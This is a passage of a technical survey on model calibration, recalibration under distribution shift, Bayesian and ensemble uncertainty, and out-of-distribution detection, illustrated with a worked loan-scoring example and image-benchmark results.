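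Their theorem states that if a model is perfectly calibrated and a user accepts every label above some confidence, the share of accepted labels that are right equals their average confidence. After recalibration, the 100 applicants in the first loan group each have a repayment probability of 0.80, and 20 of them still default. The calibrated score reflects the group's default rate but doesn't help the lender identify the 20. The theorem therefore limits what calibrated scores can do, but it doesn't show that recalibration worsens a model's ranking.

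The evidence that calibration can impair separation in practice comes from experiments on six image datasets. Huang and colleagues measure separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A calibration method called DOR scored below uncorrected CLIP on all six datasets, by between 0.002 and 0.016. But DOR uses a fine-tuned version of CLIP and was compared with the original, so the fine-tuning may account for some of the loss. Another method, FeatureClipping, raised the score on four datasets and lowered it on two. These results don't show that calibration usually impairs separation.

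Huang and colleagues trained a small network to choose a temperature for each image, using a loss that penalises confident mistakes and low-confidence correct answers. This raised the average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84. When they tested it on classes absent from the calibration set, the gains shrank to between 0.001 and 0.010. The network seems to have learned which of the familiar classes CLIP tends to get wrong, and little of that carried over to new ones.

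### Good on average, wrong for a group

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 cases a confidence of 0.9. Of these, 960 are familiar and the model gets 880 of them right. The other 40 are novel and it gets 20 right. That makes 900 right out of 1,000, so the reliability diagram shows perfect calibration. But the model's accuracy is about 92 percent on the familiar cases and only 50 percent on the novel ones. If the novel share later rises from 4 to 40 percent and the accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy will fall to 75 percent and the ECE will rise from zero to 0.15.

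In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted one temperature to a pool of ImageNet photographs that included 75 combinations of distortion type and strength. The corrected network was well calibrated on the pool as a whole but much less well calibrated on individual distortions. They are concerned about a diagnostic model that serves 20 hospitals, each of which needs probabilities that are valid for its own patients.

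They fit a separate temperature for each source of data, then train a linear regression to predict the right temperature from the network's features. A new image therefore gets its own temperature, even if nobody knows which source it resembles. On microscope images of cells from experiments absent from the calibration data, the average ECE of one network was 20.7 percent uncorrected, 11.8 percent with a single temperature and 5.1 percent with predicted temperatures. For a vision transformer on unseen photographic distortions, predicted temperatures reduced ECE only slightly, from 4.0 percent with a single temperature to 3.9 percent. The method should work best when a new source resembles the old ones.

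Multicalibration is a more general requirement that the model be calibrated both overall and within each group on a list the developer makes in advance. The groups may overlap, such as applicants under 25, self-employed applicants and applicants with high debt. One way to achieve this is to find a group and a probability level where the average prediction is off by more than some tolerance, shift those predictions to close the gap, and repeat. Shifting the predictions for a share s of all cases by a gap g lowers the average squared error by s × g². Since that error can't fall below zero, the process must end if it ignores very small groups and gaps. In the example of 1,000 cases, it would move the predictions for the novel cases from 0.90 to 0.50 and those for the familiar cases to about 0.92.

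Multicalibration improves on a single temperature because it can give novel cases lower confidence than familiar ones. But someone must first define the group, and the calibration set must contain labelled cases from it. Even with 40 novel cases, the estimate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The lender could define "income above 3" as a group, but it has made no loans to such applicants, so multicalibration would leave the novel applicant's confidence of 0.999 unchanged.

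Making the groups smaller doesn't produce a guarantee for each person. A single applicant either repays or defaults, and one outcome can't show whether the right probability was 0.7 or 0.9. A narrow enough group will also contain no past loans, and then, as in Young's construction, the lender can't determine the right probability from data elsewhere. The lender has to assume that similar applicants repay at similar rates, and that assumption is weakest for people who resemble nobody in the data.

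### When the inputs change after calibration

A developer can sometimes correct for a change in the population by reweighting the calibration cases. If novel cases rise from 4 to 40 percent, each of the 40 novel cases in the calibration set should count ten times and each familiar case 0.625 times. The weighted accuracy is then 75 percent, which is correct for the new population. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* explains that this works only if the rule linking inputs to labels hasn't changed and the old data cover the new inputs, so reweighting can't help at an income of 8, where there are no loans in the data.

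More often, developers fit a temperature once and keep using it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested this practice by fitting temperatures on ordinary data and then applying 16 kinds of distortion, at five strengths each, to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Temperature scaling kept ECE low under slight distortions, but ECE rose considerably as the distortions got stronger. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks worked better under strong distortion.

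In the experiment closest to a lender's situation, Ovadia and colleagues predicted clicks on online advertisements from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. When they simulated change by replacing categorical values at random, the recalibrated model had a worse Brier score than the uncorrected one.

Two years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models and found that some newer designs, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Their calibration still got worse as distortions grew stronger, but more slowly than in older models. Guo and colleagues had found that larger networks were worse calibrated. In the newer study, larger models were only slightly worse calibrated on familiar images and usually better calibrated on distorted ones.

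Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three more recent image models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling corrected this well, reducing the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. On distorted images, the uncorrected models became better calibrated, because their accuracy fell faster than their confidence and the gap between the two narrowed. Recalibration closes that gap beforehand, so the same fall in accuracy can leave a recalibrated model more overconfident. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 80 percent and is right about 88 percent of familiar images. Recalibration raises its confidence to 88 percent. If accuracy on distorted images then falls to 75 percent and confidence doesn't change, the recalibrated model is overconfident by 13 points and the uncorrected one by 5.

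This happened with a model called EVA, where temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the strongest. The newer models' resilience also seems to depend on their training data. When Hekler and colleagues adapted two of these models to photographs of skin lesions, calibration error grew with distortion, as it had with older models. They attribute the resilience on ImageNet to extensive earlier training on similar images, which a hospital or a lender may not have.

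*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also found little benefit from fitting a temperature in advance, in this case for satellite images. A temperature fitted on clear images barely changed one model's ECE under moderate cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403. The paper concludes that developers have to measure calibration under shift and design for it, because these corrections after training can't restore it.

One proposed improvement chooses the temperature for each case by its rank in confidence. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues that this method stays reliable under shift as long as the order of the confidences is roughly preserved, which it considers a mild assumption. The method would still fail for the novel applicant, who ranks first in confidence and would get the temperature meant for the safest familiar borrowers.

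The broadest test on naturally occurring shifts had more encouraging results. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports on 420 models trained on eight tasks, with shifts such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue samples with a different stain. For single models, the most effective step was to add unrelated images, in this case photographs of textures, to the calibration set. About one for every ten ordinary images was enough. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shift.

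The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar images. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so the textures can help only by changing the temperature for every image, probably by raising it. The lender could similarly add implausible applications to its calibration set and become more cautious about everyone, but the novel applicant would still rank first. For ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse. Ensembles did best under shift when Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated each member on ordinary data before averaging the predictions.

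## Can a model be built to be unsure where it has no data?

Recalibration adjusts confidence using only the logit, so in a two-class model it can't give the novel applicant lower confidence than a familiar one with a smaller logit. To do that, a developer has to change the model so that its confidence also depends on how much training data lies near the input.

### Averaging over plausible weights

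The lender's past loans don't determine the loan model's weights exactly. Bayesian methods give every setting of the weights a plausibility, based on how well it fits the data and on a starting assumption called the prior. The model then averages the predictions of all the settings, counting more plausible settings more heavily, instead of using only the best one.

Suppose the plausible values of the two weights follow normal distributions centred on 1 and −0.5, each with a variance of 0.25. An applicant's logit then also varies from one plausible model to another, with variance

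v = 0.25 × (income² + debt²)

This is 0.25 for the ordinary applicant and 17 for the novel one. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, approximate the averaged probability by shrinking the logit:

averaged probability ≈ σ(z / √(1 + (π/8) × v))

For the novel applicant, the divisor is 2.77, so the logit falls from 7 to 2.53 and the probability from 0.999 to 0.93. For the ordinary applicant, the divisor is 1.05, so the probability falls only from 0.73 to 0.72. As with temperature scaling, the borderline applicant stays at 0.50 and the decision boundary doesn't move.

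Unlike a temperature, the divisor differs between applicants. The most promising familiar applicant, at (3, −3), now gets 0.94, so the novel applicant no longer ranks first. But 0.93 is still far above the lender's threshold of 0.8, and moving farther out doesn't help. The logit and the square root of its variance both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio settles at a constant. Along the line through the novel applicant, the probability approaches 0.94, not one half. Far from the data, nearly every plausible model is certain, and about 4.5 percent of them are certain of default. The average then just reflects how the models split. (The exact limit is about 0.955, and the formula's 0.94 is an approximation.)

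Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the formula gives two-class ReLU networks a similar confidence ceiling below 1. For the loan weights, the ceiling over all directions is 0.97. They also prove that treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough, which reduces the computation needed. A developer can apply the method to a finished network, without retraining it, by using a Laplace approximation. This involves measuring how sharply the training loss rises as each weight changes, and giving a large variance to weights that can change a lot without raising the loss.

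Averaging helps less as the amount of data grows. A variance of 0.25 corresponds to about 20 past loans. With 2,000 loans, the variance falls to about 0.0025, and the novel applicant's averaged probability is back at 0.999. A wider prior can't fix this, because with that many loans the variance depends almost entirely on the data.

### Making the variance grow faster

A second paper by the same researchers, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), brings the limit down to one half. For that, the logit's variance has to grow faster than the square of the distance, and the extension makes it grow with the cube.

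It does this by adding infinitely many ReLU features to the model. Each feature is zero until the input passes a certain point, and then it rises with an unknown slope that averages zero. These points are evenly spaced and continue outward forever. An input farther out has passed more of them, so more unknown slopes contribute to its logit. The average logit doesn't change, but for the loan model the variance increases by

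s × (|income|³ + |debt|³) / 6

where s is a strength that the developer chooses. The formula's divisor now grows with distance to the power 1.5, while the logit grows only in proportion to distance. The shrunken logit therefore approaches zero, and the probability approaches one half. The table uses s = 1.

| Applicant | Original model | Averaging, 20 loans | Averaging, 2,000 loans | 2,000 loans and extension |
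|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Best familiar (3, −3) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Novel (8, 2) | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.999 | 0.77 |
| Ten times as far (80, 20) | 1.000 | 0.94 | 1.000 | 0.59 |

With the extension, the lender turns down the novel applicant and still approves the best familiar one, which would not be possible at any temperature. The added variance doesn't shrink as loans accumulate, because it depends on how quickly the developer chooses to distrust the model.

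The formula measures how extreme each feature is on its own. It would catch a clerk's extra zero in the income, but it adds little variance for an input that combines ordinary values in an unusual way or falls in a gap in the middle of the data. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) object that methods of this kind correct confidence only far from the training data and give little attention to unfamiliar inputs close to it.

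### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a simpler way to average over plausible models. The developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their predicted probabilities. If the networks' predictions differ in regions without training data, the average is less confident there.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles with other methods on ImageNet. A deep ensemble was clearly better than a single network at detecting images far from the training data, which were photographs of textures and of plants and animals. A single network was highly competitive at deciding which ordinary test images to abstain on. Evidential networks, which learn to output their own uncertainty in one pass, were among the worst at both tasks.

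However, disagreement among the networks can be a poor measure of the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. Young proves this for two situations. One uses the earlier construction with a hidden bit that cannot be inferred from familiar data. The developer trains networks across many simulated datasets, and they all learn the best prediction, an even split between the labels. In an experiment with eight small networks, a standard measure of their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035, while the true model uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The networks' predictions were rightly uncertain, but anyone who used disagreement to find unfamiliar inputs would have missed this input.

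The other situation is a linear model with more weights than examples. Training never changes the weights in directions along which the data don't vary, so they keep their random starting values there. Disagreement then depends on how widely the developer spread those values, and the developer could make it as large or small as they like without learning anything about the problem.

The loan model's loss, by contrast, has a single lowest point, so every random start leads to the same weights, and the ensemble would still give the novel applicant 0.999.

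### Distance-aware networks and an extra class

Two well-known methods, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), try to make a single network track how far an input is from the training data. Both limit how much each layer can distort distances, so that very different inputs still have different features in the last layer. SNGP then replaces the final weighted sum with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. DDU fits bell-shaped clusters to the training features and measures their density at a new input's features.

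Suppose the lender fits one such cluster to its applicants, and income and debt are independent and normally distributed. The density at (8, 2) is then about 350 trillion times lower than at (1, 0). Density also separates the borderline applicant from the one at (4, 8), although both have a confidence of 0.50. Rashid and colleagues point out that methods like DDU assume the features form such clusters, and that the developer has to set a new threshold for each dataset. They also found that these methods were not competitive on realistic unfamiliar images.

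Their own method adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary extra class doesn't guarantee anything far from the data, because its logit grows in proportion to distance like all the others and may lose to one of them. Rashid and colleagues therefore compute the extra logit from the squares of the last layer's features:

z_extra = Σ_j w_j × feature_j² + b, with every w_j > 0

A squared term eventually outgrows any linear one. One proof shows that no original class's probability can approach 1 as the input moves away from the training data. Another shows that, for ReLU networks, the extra class gets the highest probability in almost every direction.

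For the loan model, suppose the repayment logit is z, the default logit is 0 and the extra logit is 0.25 × (income² + debt²) − 4. These numbers are chosen by hand, but the actual method learns them.

| Applicant | Repay | Default | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Borderline (0.5, 1) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Best familiar (3, −3) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Novel (8, 2) | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 0.998 |

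This output is more useful to a lender than a lowered probability. A repayment probability of 0.77 would lead to an automatic refusal, but the label "unfamiliar" lets the lender send the application to a person. But the proof applies only to inputs far from the data. For the extra class to catch unfamiliar inputs closer to the data, the model must be trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

### Training on stand-in outliers

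Developers can also use such examples without adding a class, by penalising the network for confidence on them. Hein and colleagues proposed two versions that use noise. In CEDA, half of every training batch is noise images, and the loss on them is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. ACET also searches around each noise image for the variation that makes the network most confident, and trains on it. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

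| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

ACET, which trains a network to be unsure on noise, cut confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26. It had no effect on confidence on CIFAR-100, whose images are more like the network's training data. A network can learn that noise is unfamiliar without learning how photographs of a new class differ from those of familiar classes.

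Outlier exposure, introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2018, replaces the noise with real images from another collection. Even a few such images can help when a developer adapts a pretrained network, according to work reviewed in *Position* (2026). The developer chooses the collection, which may not resemble what the network later encounters.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, make outliers from the training images. They compress each image into a short list of numbers and use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to divide a space into cells, one per training image. They then find neighbouring cells whose images differ most sharply, blend across the border between them, and turn the result back into a picture. These blends mix features of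 different classes and look more like real photographs than noise does. The paper compares several methods on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10 | Confidence on house numbers | Confidence on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8% | 84% | 86% |
| ACET | 6.9% | 82% | 82% |
| Outlier exposure | 6.8% | 56% | 81% |
| Optimal-transport samples | 7.5% | 13% | 65% |

The new samples lowered confidence on CIFAR-100 far more than the other methods did, to 65 percent, but that is still high for images that belong to none of the ten classes. The method made about 30 percent more mistakes than ordinary training, although Tang and colleagues say it doesn't sacrifice accuracy. Their version of ACET barely lowered confidence on house numbers, so the large drop that Hein and colleagues found may depend on the network or the training details.

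On ImageNet, the new method raised average confidence on ordinary test images from 80 to 89 percent while accuracy fell from 76 to 74 percent. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is about 15 points here, but the paper reports an ECE below 3 percent. Its claim that calibration on familiar images stays close to the original is therefore doubtful.

### The tests by Li and colleagues

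*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these remedies share a basic flaw. A classifier learns to tell its own classes apart, and being unsure which class is right, even with good reason, is different from judging that the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The paper tests three of the remedies.

One study modelled uncertainty by applying last-layer averaging to a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. Adding training images narrowed the range of plausible weights until the averaged model was almost the same as an ordinary one, so it got worse at recognising when an image was unfamiliar. The same happens to the loan model when the lender has 2,000 loans instead of 20.

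To test an added "other" class, Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The researchers consider an extra class the most natural solution in principle, but only when the developer can collect outliers that represent what will turn up later.

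Researchers tested outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 network, using images from other classes as the outliers. The network got better at detecting images from most of the new-class datasets, but not handwritten digits. On familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as blurred photographs or pictures from other collections, accuracy fell by over 10 percent. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of images also makes it less able to label images it could otherwise have labeled correctly. A lender that expands to a new city would have this problem, because most of the new applicants would differ only slightly from past ones.

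### How far the criticism reaches

The argument about model uncertainty assumes that enough familiar data would leave only one plausible model. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this typically isn't true of large networks, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. But that alone doesn't provide uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, since models that compute the same function agree on every input.

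Young provides a stronger reply, though not one aimed at Li and colleagues. In the hidden-bit construction, adding familiar data never reduces the true model uncertainty in the empty region. In a related simulation, that uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.0115 to 0.0145, as the number of examples grew from 2 to 32. The narrowing that Li and colleagues observed therefore comes from their model, in which familiar images determine a linear rule that applies everywhere. Young also shows that ensembles can fail to detect the remaining uncertainty, so the practical problem remains.

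The experiments suggest that more training data reduces the benefit of Bayesian methods and ensembles but doesn't eliminate it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores detected novel images better than their non-Bayesian counterparts when the training set had 5,000 images or fewer. But the ensembles that Hofman and colleagues tested on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, still helped with images very unlike the training data. Networks that start from different random weights evidently still disagree in useful ways even with that much data.

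Some failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark that had included one of the trained classes among the supposedly novel images. Correcting this error raised a detection score from 0.326 to 0.911, where 0.5 is chance. The paper presents this finding as a complement to the criticism by Li and colleagues. The error doesn't explain the results of their three tests, which used other data.

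The disagreement over outlier exposure is partly about goals. Lower accuracy on blurred photographs may be acceptable in a system that must reject new classes, but perhaps not in one that has to keep working in new conditions. Using noise as the outliers might reduce accuracy less, since CEDA and ACET had error rates of 8.9 and 8.4 percent on CIFAR-10, against 8.9 percent for ordinary training. But Hein and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on distorted images, where Li and colleagues found the largest loss.

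### What suits a table of loans

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, so advice for tabular models has to rest on how each remedy works.

For a logistic regression with a few numerical features, the best options are the extra class with a squared logit and the extension with cubic variance. Both take little computation and respond directly to an extreme income. The extra class has the advantage of marking the application as unfamiliar instead of only lowering the score. Neither can handle a new category, such as an occupation missing from the past loans, because occupations have no natural distance between them. A lender can catch new categories with a simple check for values that don't appear in the past loans.

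Averaging over weights is worthwhile for a lender with few past loans, and standard statistical software already reports the variances required. Averaging has almost no effect when there are thousands of loans and few features.

Training on outliers doesn't suit a straight-line model. Unless the boundary moves, the model can become less sure about the novel applicant only if both weights shrink, which makes it less sure about everyone else too, as a high temperature does. A decision tree can adapt more easily. If the lender adds invented applicants with incomes above 3 and labels them by coin toss, the tree can give them their own leaf, with a probability near one half. Because a tree's outermost leaf extends indefinitely, that probability would apply to every higher income. The method becomes harder to use as the number of features grows, because the invented applicants have to cover every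 direction in which a real one might be unusual. A few thousand are plenty for two features but would leave most of the space empty with 40.

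## Can unfamiliar inputs be recognised?

A novelty detector can work on a trained classifier without retraining it. It computes a score for each input, higher for inputs that look familiar, and flags every input that scores below a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using only familiar inputs, because they can't know which novel ones will appear. Most research tests detectors on new-class shift, where every label the classifier can give is wrong.

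### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar inputs and four novel ones. Ten of the familiar inputs score 0.99, five score 0.90, four score 0.80 and one scores 0.50. The novel inputs score 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40.

The false positive rate at 95 percent true positives, or FPR95, is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. Here a threshold of 0.80 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs and 2 of the 4 novel ones, so the FPR95 is 50 percent.

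An earlier section used AUROC to compare right and wrong answers. Here it is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random novel one, with ties counting half. The four novel inputs score lower than 10, 15, 19 and 20 of the 20 familiar ones, so 64 of the 80 pairs are correctly ordered and the AUROC is 0.80, compared with 0.5 for chance.

The detection rate and false alarm rate don't depend on how common novel inputs are, but the share of flags that are correct does. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, this detector flags 50 of them and 495 familiar ones, so only 9 percent of its flags are correct.

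### Four scores

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability. The energy score uses the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities:

energy = ln Σ_i e^(z_i)

Energy preserves the size of the logits, which softmax discards. If two dog breeds have logits of 9 and all other classes have far lower ones, the confidence is 0.5 and the energy is 9.7 (many papers put a minus sign in front). If the two logits are 1 and the others are still far lower, the confidence is still 0.5 but the energy is 1.7. This matters when a classifier has many similar classes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) recounts the hypothesis that a familiar image can get low confidence just because its exact class is hard to determine.

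The other two scores measure distance from the training data. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features x lie from the nearest class average μ_c, allowing for how the features vary together:

distance² = min_c (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If income and debt had a correlation of 0.8, an applicant at (2, 2) would be 2.1 units from an average of (0, 0), and one at (2, −2) would be 6.3 units away, because high income with low debt would be rare. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest training example, or to the kth closest.

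The table shows all four applied to the loan model. Each applicant's logit z becomes two class logits, z/2 and −z/2, and the calculations treat all past applicants as one cluster with uncorrelated features.

| Applicant | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest past applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1.0 | under 0.1 |
| Borderline (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.1 | under 0.1 |
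| Novel (8, 2) | 0.999 | 3.50 | 8.2 | at least 5 |
| High income, very high debt (4, 8) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 8.9 | at least 5 |

Confidence and energy scores both rank the novel applicant as the most familiar of the four. Both distance measures flag only the two applicants who resemble nobody in the data.

A lender with two numerical features could measure an applicant's distance from the training data directly. For images, the distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar their contents are, so developers compare the features in the network's last hidden layer instead. Training shaped those features to separate the familiar classes, so they may not capture what makes a new class different.

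### The argument that detectors answer other questions

Output-based scores such as confidence and energy measure whether the label is in doubt, and feature-based scores measure whether the features are unusual. Li and colleagues argue that no refinement can turn either kind into a test of whether the input came from a different population. They make the same objection to outlier training and Bayesian averaging.

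In their clearest demonstration, a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks labels 95 percent of test images correctly. Its features for dogs, which were not in its training data, almost entirely overlap with those for cats, because telling a cat from a truck doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance separates dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks gives dogs the same spread of confidence as it gives trucks.

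Because three classes make for an easy test, they also tested networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from novel images using the networks' features, which no real detector could do, and treated its remaining error as a lower bound for every feature-based method. The bound is approximate, since a nonlinear classifier might make fewer mistakes. On difficult novel classes, even the linear classifier made many mistakes. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance did much worse, partly because it counts every direction in the feature space, including those that don't help detect novel images. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by over 10 points on average. But choosing them required novel images, and the best directions for one novel dataset made detection worse on others.

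In tests of output-based scores on 14 models and three sets of novel images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted 66.5 percent of the novel ones on average. Thresholds set the same way on energy, the largest logit and the entropy of the probabilities each accepted over 60 percent of the novel images.

Detectors also sometimes mistake familiar inputs for novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, each with a valid label, so a classifier can reasonably divide its probability among those labels. Output-based scores separated these familiar images from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

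### Why density models don't settle it

A density model estimates p(x), how common each input is among the training data, without using the labels. Flagging inputs with low density seems to address the right question. Li and colleagues object that the odds that an input is novel depend on a ratio,

p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator.

They illustrate this with one feature. Familiar and novel inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A perfectly accurate density model flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger values as more likely to be novel and reaches 0.92. But that advantage depends on the novel inputs being centred to the right of 0. If they were centred on −2, the accurate model would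 still score 0.86 and the wrong one would score 0.08. Someone who doesn't know where novel inputs will fall therefore has a reason to prefer the accurate model.

A harder objection to answer is that density depends on how the developer describes the input. Recording income on a logarithmic scale changes which applicants have low density, although the applicants are the same. The level of detail matters too. Suppose half of the training images show dogs of 1,000 equally common breeds and half show cats of 10 equally common breeds. A model that tracks breeds gives every dog a density 100 times lower than every cat, and this difference doesn't help detect unfamiliar animals such as horses.

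Improving a density model also doesn't reliably improve its detection of unfamiliar inputs. As Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a density model of ImageNet features, it became steadily better at detecting new classes. Diffusion models are behind many image generators, and one trained on ImageNet failed badly at recognising close-up textures as novel. It could often reconstruct textures it had never been trained on.

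### What larger pretrained models improve

Networks trained on larger and more varied data learn more features, and some of these happen to separate new classes from familiar ones. Detection by confidence missed 83 percent of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56 percent with the largest model Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. Even with that model's features, their linear classifier had an error of over 5 percent, and the best practical detector did much worse.

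Some of this improvement may come from pretraining on the "novel" classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that developers also use for pretraining, and models pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected those images much better than other models of similar accuracy. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) looked for the same effect in another test set and found no substantial difference in detection between classes that overlapped with ImageNet-21K and classes that didn't. It did find that the type of pretraining mattered. Several models pretrained on other large collections were among the most accurate in the survey but were surprisingly poor at detecting novel classes.

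Features can also come from a pretrained model instead of a narrow classifier. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model that links tissue images to written descriptions. For each familiar diagnosis, they averaged the features of its name with those of one example slide, then flagged slides that resembled none of these averages. On over 14,700 slides, this method outperformed 40 existing detectors that used the same pretrained features. A model trained on many diseases may represent differences that a two-disease classifier could ignore.

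### Test sets full of familiar objects

Many published scores come from faulty tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of twelve sets that researchers had used as novel inputs for ImageNet classifiers. The table shows how many of these images contained an object from an ImageNet class.

| Test set | Images with a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
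| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps were obvious from the names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others were incidental, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

These images made detectors look worse than they were. A perfect detector that accepts 95 percent of familiar images would accept about 57 percent of Places, and the benchmark would count all of those as errors. The benchmark penalised better models most. In one photograph, a strong network confidently recognised oranges behind a flying fox, which counted as a mistake. A weaker network missed the oranges and wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a correct detection of novelty. Removing such images from Species lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance by 33 points and that of confidence by 26,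 so contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the methods.

It also affects the evidence from Li and colleagues, since one of their three novel sets was Textures. If a quarter of its images were familiar and the models accepted them all, correcting for this would lower the average miss rate for confidence from 66.5 to about 62 percent. Their conclusion would still hold. Their example of striped textures, which the scores couldn't separate from familiar images, is more doubtful, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the striped images often show zebras, an ImageNet class.

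Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 new classes, and checked every image by eye. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both NINCO and the larger, hand-checked ImageNet-OOD as reliable benchmarks. On NINCO, the best detector accepted as familiar 98 percent of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84 percent of doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. A network trained on ImageNet-21K correctly named 92 percent of the fur seals, so the photographs contain enough information to tell the animals apart.

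Some detectors that did well on photographs failed on much simpler images. With one modern network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image as familiar, while the network's confidence alone was enough to reject them all. A camera with a covered lens could produce such an image. An empty loan application could also be accepted as familiar if software filled the blanks with average values, because this would put the applicant at (0, 0), where the Mahalanobis distance is zero.

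### How well current methods work

On the standard benchmarks, detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs clearly better than chance, and newer methods outperform the classifier's confidence score. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares many detectors on four familiar datasets, each paired with several unfamiliar ones. The paper's own method, FOLD, measures how sharply the energy curves as the features change. The table gives AUROC, with the average FPR95 in the last column.

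| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.874 | 0.816 | 48.7% |
| Energy | 0.900 | 0.802 | 0.875 | 0.840 | 50.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.879 | 0.658 | 0.696 | 0.667 | 63.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.826 | 43.2% |
| Best FOLD variant | 0.923 | 0.822 | 0.891 | 0.880 | 40.1% |

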